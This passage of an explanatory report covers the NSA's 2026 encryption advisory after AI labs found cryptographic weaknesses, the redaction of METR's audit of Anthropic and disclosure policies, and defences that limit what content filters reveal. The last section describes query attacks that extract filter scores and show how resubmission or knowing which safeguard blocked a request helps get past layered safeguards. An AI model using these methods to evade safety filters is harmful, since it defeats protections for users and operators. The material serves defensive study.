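which is the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point G. A computer can calculate Q from k quickly, but nobody has published a practical way to find k from Q on a large enough curve. On a 256-bit curve, the best published general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. RSA needs a 3,072-bit key for similar strength, so browsers and messaging apps mostly switched to curves. The main 256-bit curves are P-256, a US government standard, and Curve25519. On the larger curve P-384, the same attack would take about 2¹⁹² steps.

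A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve efficiently. The US standards body NIST released its first finished post-quantum standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Organisations have a reason to switch before such a machine exists, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

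### From the discoveries to the warning

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. They promptly told the US government but not the public. Rumours then spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA or another major system.

On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack that slightly weakened the case for lattice cryptography. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would require a quantum computer bigger than the universe.

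The NSA issued its warning two days later, with a technical advisory for operators and their suppliers. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other federal agencies said that the AI discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call to switch. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

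### Clues in the advice

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The table lists the clues he used, with another possible explanation for each.

| What the NSA wrote or left out | Valsorda's inference | Another explanation |
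|---|---|---|
| Operators should check for curves other than P-384 and P-521, and for EdDSA, a signature scheme that usually runs on Curve25519 | P-256 and Curve25519 are weak | The NSA's approved lists already left these out |
| They should also check for pairing-based cryptography, most of which relies on groups of about 256 bits | The problem affects this size in particular | The approved lists left this out too |
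| RSA isn't among the methods to check for, and operators who can't yet use post-quantum signatures may use RSA or P-384 | Both may be safe enough for now | Earlier NSA guidance already specified both |
| The NSA recommends post-quantum cryptography in general and mentions its own stricter rules in a footnote | There is no new concern about ML-KEM or ML-DSA | The NSA may have wanted to reach readers outside government |
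| AI companies made the discoveries, and the NSA reports no progress in building quantum computers | The attack runs on ordinary computers | AI may have found a better attack for future quantum computers |
| Operators may combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, which the NSA used to oppose | The NSA is in a great hurry | The NSA may have changed its mind for other reasons |

A clue is informative only if the NSA would probably have written something else if there were no attack on curves. Hurst (2026) raised this objection the same day in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. He would have expected the NSA to recommend P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA with or without a new attack, because it had recommended them before.

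Under the formula for Glomar responses, what a reader should infer from the list depends on how likely the NSA was to publish the same list if the discoveries did not affect 256-bit curves. Suppose the reader initially gives a 25% chance that they do. If the NSA would certainly have published the same list either way, the chance stays at 25%. If there was only a 10% chance that it would have published the list when the curves were unaffected, the reader should now be 77% confident that they are affected.

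The NSA's treatment of short RSA keys supports Valsorda, however. Its earlier guidance required RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so neither 2,048-bit RSA nor P-256 was approved, and 2,048-bit RSA is usually estimated to be slightly weaker. Yet the NSA's list of methods to look for included the curves but not short RSA keys, and the agency accepted in a footnote that some older systems may need those keys. This would make sense if the NSA had a new reason to worry about curves in particular. But it offered the list only as examples, and it may have tolerated 2,048-bit RSA just because old equipment can't use anything else.

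The NSA's change of policy on combining methods is the best evidence of urgency, but it reveals little about which method is weak. A combination of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve stays secure as long as either part does, so the NSA could permit the combination even if it knew the curve was broken.

Valsorda also suggested, based on the phrase "immediate and widespread", that the attack might be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford it, and that it might get cheaper. This is his least certain inference, since officials may have chosen the words only to calm the public.

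### How other experts read the warning

Bellovin also took the advisory to mean that some curves were no longer strong enough. He relied on Valsorda's analysis, which he called the best he had seen, so his agreement adds little independent evidence. He inferred from the continued acceptance of RSA that AI systems had made no progress on factoring, or had perhaps even proved that it is hard. He also noted that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while most people don't need to worry about their shopping history being read that far in the future.

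In 2005 the NSA urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told suppliers who hadn't yet moved not to spend much on doing so, and its new list of approved methods included RSA but not P-256. The agency cited progress in quantum computing, but Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the real reason was a secret attack on 256-bit curves. Wang asks how else the NSA could be confident that an attack only weeks old won't soon extend to P-384.

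This is speculation, and the NSA may not be confident at all. It recommended P-384 only as a stopgap and may have had nothing better to offer. But if Wang is right, the agency's recommendation also revealed something about its own codebreaking.

People who may have had inside knowledge disagreed in public. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that his company had received a briefing and told engineers to assume, perhaps as a precaution, that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several other views. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a system broken when an attack takes fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. Rob Joyce,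 formerly of the NSA, thought that people were reading too much into the advice.

### The statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed part of what outsiders had inferred. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, which rules out a software bug or a leak like the padding oracle. They also said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

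This left the older public-key methods, which are RSA, elliptic curves and the original form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which relies on a problem related to the one behind elliptic curves. For a reader who had thought these three and lattices equally likely, ruling out lattices gave log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, of information. Naming the affected method would have given two bits. But counting bits understates what an attacker gained from the announcements. The hard part is finding the attack, and a rival who knows one exists has a much better reason to spend computing time looking for it.

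By 6 December, neither the companies nor the government had confirmed that the weaknesses affected 256-bit curves, that RSA was safe, or that an attack would run on ordinary computers. Valsorda's conclusion about curves was still an inference, though a plausible one that Schneier's source supported.

The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. Those timelines could help a rival estimate how capable a model would have to be to find the weaknesses. But the companies revealed that they had made their discoveries separately, which suggests that success didn't depend on one laboratory's special technique. They didn't say whether they had found the same weakness.

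### The reported request to pause research

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated closely with it. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request when Faisal wrote. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime.

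The companies did not announce a pause on 5 December. They said they would strengthen safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they defended their own research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who had just argued in Fortune that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

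The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support Goldwasser's argument. The two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third may soon do the same, and pausing the research would leave defenders unsure whether their stopgaps still worked. But both companies are at the frontier of AI, and their success doesn't show how soon less advanced laboratories could follow. Her argument is also about whether to do the research, so it doesn't rule out keeping the results secret for a time.

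### Confusion and haste

The partial disclosure caused much confusion. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the warning as a response to Anthropic's lattice papers, a link the companies later ruled out. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more cautious, noting that the NSA had referred to more than one company and had left its advice on lattice standards unchanged. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed to the NSA a claim it had not made. On the same day, the experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

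Constantin (2026) reported in *NSA encryption warning flags elliptic curves as bitcoin hits a two-year low* that bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit curve to protect its users' wallets, fell to a two-year low. Within hours of the warning, the owners of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer address formats, according to a CoinDesk story quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

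Soghoian blames official silence for the panic. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published only a short statement, late on 3 December, and named no algorithm in it. NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after reviewing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian takes that research to mean the published lattice papers, and the statement did not appear to address the secret findings. As he understands it, the experts who know more have had to promise secrecy. This left the public to rely on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST as the government's public voice.

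He also fears an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) makes a similar point about the NSA's call for an "immediate" transition. Organisations should start now, but they will cause outages if they try to complete the transition immediately. In September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers require.

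In return, defenders gained time. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency kept its existing timetable, which calls for the most important work to be complete by the start of 2031. If an attack becomes practical between those dates, organisations that acted on the warning will have gained a great deal. But they can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, so slowing attackers' progress may do more to protect those messages than migrating faster.

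### Whether a vaguer warning would have worked

The NSA could have told defenders most of what they needed without hinting at elliptic curves. Post-quantum methods replace RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, so the main instruction is the same whichever one is weak. Hurst and the R Street Institute point out that organisations didn't need to know the details to begin switching. For systems that can't yet switch, the NSA also told operators to use the strongest older methods on its approved list. If it hadn't gone on to name examples of what to look for, Valsorda would have lacked much of his evidence about curves.

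Leaving out the AI discoveries would have been harder. The NSA had been telling suppliers to prepare for post-quantum cryptography since 2015, and another reminder might have achieved little. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, a system for authenticating internet addresses. US agencies had to adopt it by December 2009, and almost 17 years later NIST still finds federal domains that haven't. The news that AI had found real weaknesses gave defenders a reason to hurry, but it also alerted attackers that there were weaknesses to find.

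A vaguer warning would also have been less useful to people outside government who didn't know the NSA's approved list. The most revealing part of the advice, that it was urgent to replace P-256 with RSA or P-384, was also the most useful to them. People who can't yet install post-quantum signatures need a stopgap, and they may see no reason to stop using P-256 unless someone explains the urgency.

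The secret might have come out anyway, because companies that know about a weakness have to change their products in public. Wang notes that Google's Chrome browser is dropping certificates based on P-256 but not those based on RSA, so even someone who never saw the advisory could suspect a problem with curves. Companies could have hidden which method was weak only by phasing out all the older methods on the same schedule, which would probably have delayed the most urgent repairs.

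## Audit reports and their redactions

Readers of the NSA's warning had to guess at the evidence behind it. In an outside audit, the auditor sees a company's confidential material and tells the public what it implies without publishing it. But the company often decides what the report may include, so readers have to judge the gaps in the evidence as well as the conclusions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

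METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it access and free use of their models.

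METR had unusually deep access. Its list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power spent on each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves, so it could question staff about a test score but couldn't run the model again to check it.

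METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was subject to redaction. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. The report states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

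Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster, so its stated concern was competitors rather than people who want to misuse a model. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had cited both concerns as reasons for not publishing everything, since some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

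The safety and commercial motives for the redactions are hard to separate in this case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and publishing details that helped a rival go faster would work against that. The same details are also worth money to Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

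METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions, but METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Suppose an entry in such a table read "results of replacing human graders with a model in coding tasks". A rival would learn that the company had tried this, which may be the valuable part. The entry "an unpublished training result" would give away much less, but readers couldn't tell how much the missing result matters. If the first entry picks out one of 32 equally likely experiments, it reveals five bits, while the second reveals two bits if it picks out one of four equally likely broad categories.

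METR's earlier reports on AI companies depended much less on hidden evidence. When readers asked about its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato wrote in a forum comment that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes. Such statements reveal no company secrets, and they make the November statement informative. If METR never commented on redactions, readers couldn't tell that the November report depends much more on hidden evidence than the earlier ones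 do.

### What a published conclusion gives away

An auditor's conclusion reveals something about the evidence behind it, even when the company has removed that evidence. If the public and hidden evidence are independent, then

final odds = initial odds × weight of public evidence × weight of hidden evidence

Suppose a reader and an auditor both start with even odds on some claim, and the public evidence raises them to 2 to 1. If the auditor then announces odds of 6 to 1, the reader can work out that the hidden evidence favours the claim by a factor of three, but learns nothing about what that evidence contains.

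METR's public figures come mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Since METR's overall estimate is about 2, a rival can infer that the hidden evidence doesn't strongly contradict the benchmarks.

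Mowshowitz goes further and infers from the report that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, but even the most informative evidence available can leave much unsettled. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

By Mowshowitz's account, METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Rivals may have learned more from this conclusion. A competitor deciding whether to invest heavily in automated research now knows that an outsider with deep access saw no barrier ahead, though it doesn't know how Anthropic got this far. The cryptography announcement encouraged rivals in the same way.

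### Two versions of the August Risk Report

On the same day, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR had read both the public version and a private one. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

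The public sentence matches the private central estimate, so it isn't false. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. The public wording left out this uncertainty, which mattered to the decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

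Readers can see where a black bar hides text, but only someone with both versions can tell that a sentence was rewritten for the public. It counts in Anthropic's favour that this comparison was published, because the company also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

Summaries can hide evidence in the same way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, notes that Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the Risk Report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public saw only in summary. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Counting the redactions in the Risk Report would therefore have made it look much more open than it was.

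### The auditor's copy

Sharing confidential material with an auditor gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation, partly so that fewer staff know each secret. METR (2026) also describes two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

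This gives companies a legitimate reason to limit what auditors see, regardless of what auditors publish. But it is a weak reason to redact a report, because redaction removes nothing from the auditor's files.

### Rules on redaction

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a report with each new model, and the largest developers to publish a safety framework as well. Developers may redact these documents but must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

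Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models to begin in August 2026. Signatories give their full framework and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks.

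The table compares both with METR's agreement and with the US Freedom of Information Act, which applies to government records.

| Arrangement | Grounds for removal | What readers must be told | Who holds the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's agreement with Anthropic | Any non-public information | Nothing, but METR may say whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | Anthropic; METR staff have seen the evidence |
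| SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | The nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows | The developer, for five years |
| EU Code of Practice | Protecting safety and security measures, or sensitive commercial information | No explanation of individual removals | The developer and the AI Office |
| Freedom of Information Act | Nine exemptions, including national security and trade secrets | Which exemption covers each deletion, unless saying so would itself do harm | The agency, and a judge can inspect it |

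All these arrangements let a company protect commercial secrets, so a redaction can be convenient for the company and still follow the rules. SB 53 helps ordinary readers most, because a developer that removes a passage to protect a trade secret can't let readers assume it was removed for public safety. The EU Code is most useful to the regulator, which can compare the full report with the summary, but someone who reads only the summary may not know that anything is missing.

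SB 53's redaction rule covers documents that developers publish to comply with the law. A report that METR publishes about Anthropic isn't one of them, so readers learned of the redactions only because METR had negotiated the right to mention them. An auditor whose contract lacked that right could have published the same conclusions without mentioning the missing evidence.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. In principle this covers misleading paraphrases as well as redactions. But an official would have to see the private version to notice that the public one was misleading, and the redaction rule requires the developer to keep the original but not to hand it over.

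### The US government's testing framework

The US government has unpublished rules for testing AI models. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes them as a framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release, and says almost nobody knows what it contains. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September 2026 the government released 132 pages, nearly all redacted. Marcus could learn little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

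Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria for regulating AI would invite corruption and abuse, as well as mistakes that more openness could prevent. She expected to agree on a timetable for further releases soon. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents.

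Some of this secrecy may be justified, because the records could include test questions about cyberattacks or weaknesses that officials have found in particular models. The case for hiding the framework's criteria is weaker. The Information calls the framework voluntary, and companies can hardly volunteer without knowing some of its terms. If the largest developers know the terms, secrecy mainly affects the public, outside scientists and smaller competitors. The compromise that Truong and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, with private questions and a public design, would fit here too.

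In a dispute over government secrecy, a judge can demand a public explanation or read the secret documents, as in the *Glomar Explorer* case. Nobody has an equivalent right to challenge what Anthropic removed from METR's report. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company.

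### When an evaluator finds a flaw

Redaction rights determine what a company can remove from a report. Evaluators also choose to withhold some information, especially when they discover a weakness that attackers could use. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, requires evaluators to publish a policy for such cases and follow it.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, adopted in August 2026 is designed to satisfy this requirement. It has a separate rule for security vulnerabilities, which it defines as flaws that nearly everyone agrees are undesirable, that malicious people could soon exploit, and that the developer could feasibly fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce normally tells the public within 60 days, unless the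 developer is making a real effort to fix the problem and both agree to wait longer. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers could allow longer secrecy for a serious biological finding.

Most behavioral flaws in models, such as flattery, manipulation or harm to users' mental health, fall into the other category. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any warning. It asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public in the meantime. This is sensible because a parent choosing a chatbot for a child benefits from knowing that one of them is manipulative, an attacker gains little from knowing it, and delay would mostly protect the developer's sales.

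The policy allows Transluce to withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially if anyone can download the system, making it impossible to patch. Transluce may also withhold some of the exact inputs that trigger a flaw, even from the developer, so that it can test the fix later. A developer with the full list could block those inputs without fixing the underlying weakness, much as a model can learn the answers to a public test.

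The biggest exception arises when Transluce works with privileged access under a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement may prevent it from following its own policy, and Transluce promises only to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. The 60-day limit is therefore less dependable for flaws that only an insider could discover than for flaws that Transluce finds from outside, which other researchers might also find.

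### Telling a security redaction from a convenient one

A reader who sees only the public version can judge a redaction by asking who would benefit from the missing text. A method for getting past a safeguard would help attackers, and a training technique would help rivals. The number of staff who objected to a release would help neither much, so removing it would be suspicious. Readers can apply this test only if the report describes what is missing, which is why METR's table is useful despite its limits.

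An auditor with both versions can do better by checking whether the removals favour the company. For example, a report might rest on 40 pieces of evidence, half of them unfavourable to the company, and its redacted version might omit 20 of the 40. If the removals had nothing to do with how the evidence made the company look, about ten of the 20 would be unfavourable, and 14 or more would be unfavourable only about 1.3% of the time. The auditor could publish the number of unfavourable pieces removed without revealing any of the evidence.

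A lopsided count doesn't prove bad faith, however, and at Anthropic it might mean very little. Evidence that AI is rapidly speeding up research both alarms the public and helps competitors, so redactions made for honest commercial reasons would remove a lot of alarming evidence. The auditor would also have to decide which evidence is unfavourable, and METR found much of what it saw ambiguous.

The auditor can instead say whether it considers the redactions justified. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the full and redacted versions and judged the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. It also worked from an unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and again discussed the redactions. In November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for redacting without endorsing it. According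 to Brinsa, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects mainly to that reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outsiders must trust an evaluator not to lie, but doesn't think they should also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can tell which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's financial independence from Anthropic doesn't fully answer this worry, since METR still needs Anthropic's permission to come back.

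Cotra also wants published evidence to be detailed enough for competing developers to learn from and copy one another's safety work. This conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting. The conflict is small for a method of monitoring AI agents, which would make a rival safer without making its models much more capable. It is much larger for training measurements, which outsiders need to judge how fast AI is progressing and rivals could use to speed up. A company can believably cite competition as its reason for redacting the measurements, but readers have good grounds for doubt if it also redacts the monitoring method for that reason.

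Some reasons for redacting an audit report expire. A weakness is no longer dangerous to publish once the developer has fixed it, and training details lose much of their value to rivals when better methods replace them. A company could therefore set a review date for each redaction and restore the text when the reason no longer applies. This would make it harder to keep hiding a passage only because it is embarrassing, since the company would need a new reason each time it postponed the release. SB 53 requires the unredacted originals to be kept for five years, which is long enough to make this practical, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them afterwards.

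## Limiting what a running filter gives away

A company can check an audit report line by line before publishing it, but a running filter responds to strangers continuously, so its operator has to decide in advance what every reply will contain. Each way of revealing less also has a drawback for honest users.

### Verdicts and rounded scores

The simplest measure is to return verdicts without scores. In the experiments described earlier, this meant that copying a simple model took about 50 times as many queries. But some customers need scores, because a children's website and a news archive want to block at different levels. If the operator lets customers set their own threshold and returns only verdicts, an attacker can submit one input at ten thresholds and learn its score to within 1/1,024. Offering only three fixed settings, such as strict, medium and lenient, limits what the attacker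 learns to two bits per input.

Rounded scores reveal less than exact scores but more than verdicts alone. A score rounded to one decimal place has 11 possible values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits, and most small changes to an input don't change it. But the reported score switches from 0.1 to 0.2 where the exact score is 0.15, and an attacker can find that point by repeated halving, just as they would find the decision boundary. For the filter with 20 features, this takes about as many queries as using verdicts alone. If the filter blocks only scores above 0.5, though, the attacker can do this with hardly any rejected queries, so they run little risk of an account ban.

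### Noise

An operator can also add random noise to each score. An attacker who sends the same input n times and averages the replies reduces noise of size σ to σ/√n, provided the noise is independent each time. For example, 100 repeats reduce noise of 0.1 to 0.01. To prevent this, the operator can calculate the noise from the input and a secret key, so the same input always gets the same noise. The attacker can still get fresh noise by changing one pixel each time. The operator then has to recognise near-copies or limit the number of queries.

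Noise still makes an attack much slower, because most attacks depend on small differences between scores. Suppose two nearly identical inputs have true scores 0.001 apart, and the noise in each reply has a standard deviation of 0.04. The attacker must send each input about 3,200 times and average the replies to reduce the noise in the difference to 0.001. A larger change to the input that moves the score by 0.01 needs only 32 repeats of each input, but it traces a curved boundary less accurately. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the noise the attacker adds to inputs.

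Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added noise to each image before classifying it, which disrupts even attackers who see only verdicts. The noise was slight, about 2.5 on the usual 255-level brightness scale. On ImageNet, it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 87.9% to 10.0% when each could make 20,000 queries. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%.

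Byun and colleagues argue that averaging can't fully undo this kind of noise, because a neural network's average score over noisy copies differs from its score for the clean image. In their simplest example, the score is the sum of the squared pixel values. For a black image of ImageNet size, the average would be about 15 instead of 0. But the noise adds the same 15 to every image's average, so an attacker who compares two images still gets the correct difference between their scores.

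Their experiments show that repeating queries helps an attacker who can send many of them. Against noisy CIFAR-10 images, HopSkipJump succeeded 23% of the time with 10,000 queries. When it sent each query 20 times and took the most common label, it used 200,000 queries and succeeded 47% of the time. With 200,000 queries and no repeats, it succeeded only 31% of the time.

Random verdicts also mean that resubmitting a forbidden image can get it past a content filter. If noise gives the image a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it through at least once. Honest users suffer too, since the filter may block one person's photo but accept a friend's identical copy. In Byun and colleagues' tests, the noise changed the label of about 2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

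These results come from laboratory models. Real services often compress images anyway, and Panebianco and colleagues found that this can weaken an adversarial change. Compression alters every copy of an image in the same way, so an attacker can't undo it by averaging. But an attacker who probes a service through its normal upload page sees scores for the compressed image, and can search for changes that survive compression.

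### Misleading scores

Some defences keep the correct label but distort the scores in a fixed way, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. One of them, AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers"), changes the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the two leading labels. An attacker tries to shrink this gap to zero. The simplest version of AAA divides the scale into intervals, six units long by default, and reverses the values within each one. When an attacker lowers the true margin from 4 to 3, the reported margin rises from 2 to 3, so the attacker appears to be moving away from the boundary between the two labels.

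Attackers who suspect the trick can look for changes that increase the reported margin instead. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested this in *Dashed Line Defense* and proposed a distortion that alternates between rising and falling in narrow bands, so that neither direction is reliable. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that one of their classifiers labelled correctly, out of those it got right without any defence.

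| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most damaging of four attack tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Input noise | 95.7% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| AAA, simplest version | 100% | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, improved version | 100% | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 76.4% | 66.3% |

The two AAA rows show how misleading a test can be when the attacker doesn't adapt. The last row could also mislead, because Fu and colleagues chose the tactics themselves, and all four are variants of one attack with 2,500 queries per image.

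In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate distortion for each query. They use the model's internal gradients to find scores that will point the attacker in the wrong direction, while keeping the top label the same and limiting the total change.

Distorting scores can never protect a filter better than withholding them, because an attacker can ignore the scores and use the verdicts. It makes sense only where customers need scores, and it makes those scores unreliable. With Fu and colleagues' settings, a margin of 5.9 becomes 0.03. If there are only two labels, this makes a classifier that is 99.7% confident appear 51% confident.

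### One reply for every component

An AI system may have a request filter, a model trained to refuse some requests, and an output filter. If users can tell which of the three blocked a query, each query has four possible outcomes and can reveal two bits instead of one. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this knowledge helps attackers get past layered safeguards.

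To hide the reason for a refusal, the operator must send the same message in every case and also disguise the timing. A request filter can react before the model has written anything, while an output filter may interrupt a reply halfway through. The operator must therefore hold back each reply until all the checks are complete and send every refusal after a similar delay. As a result, users can't watch an answer appear as the model writes it, and after a refusal they can't tell whether to rephrase the question, report a fault or ask about a restriction on their account.

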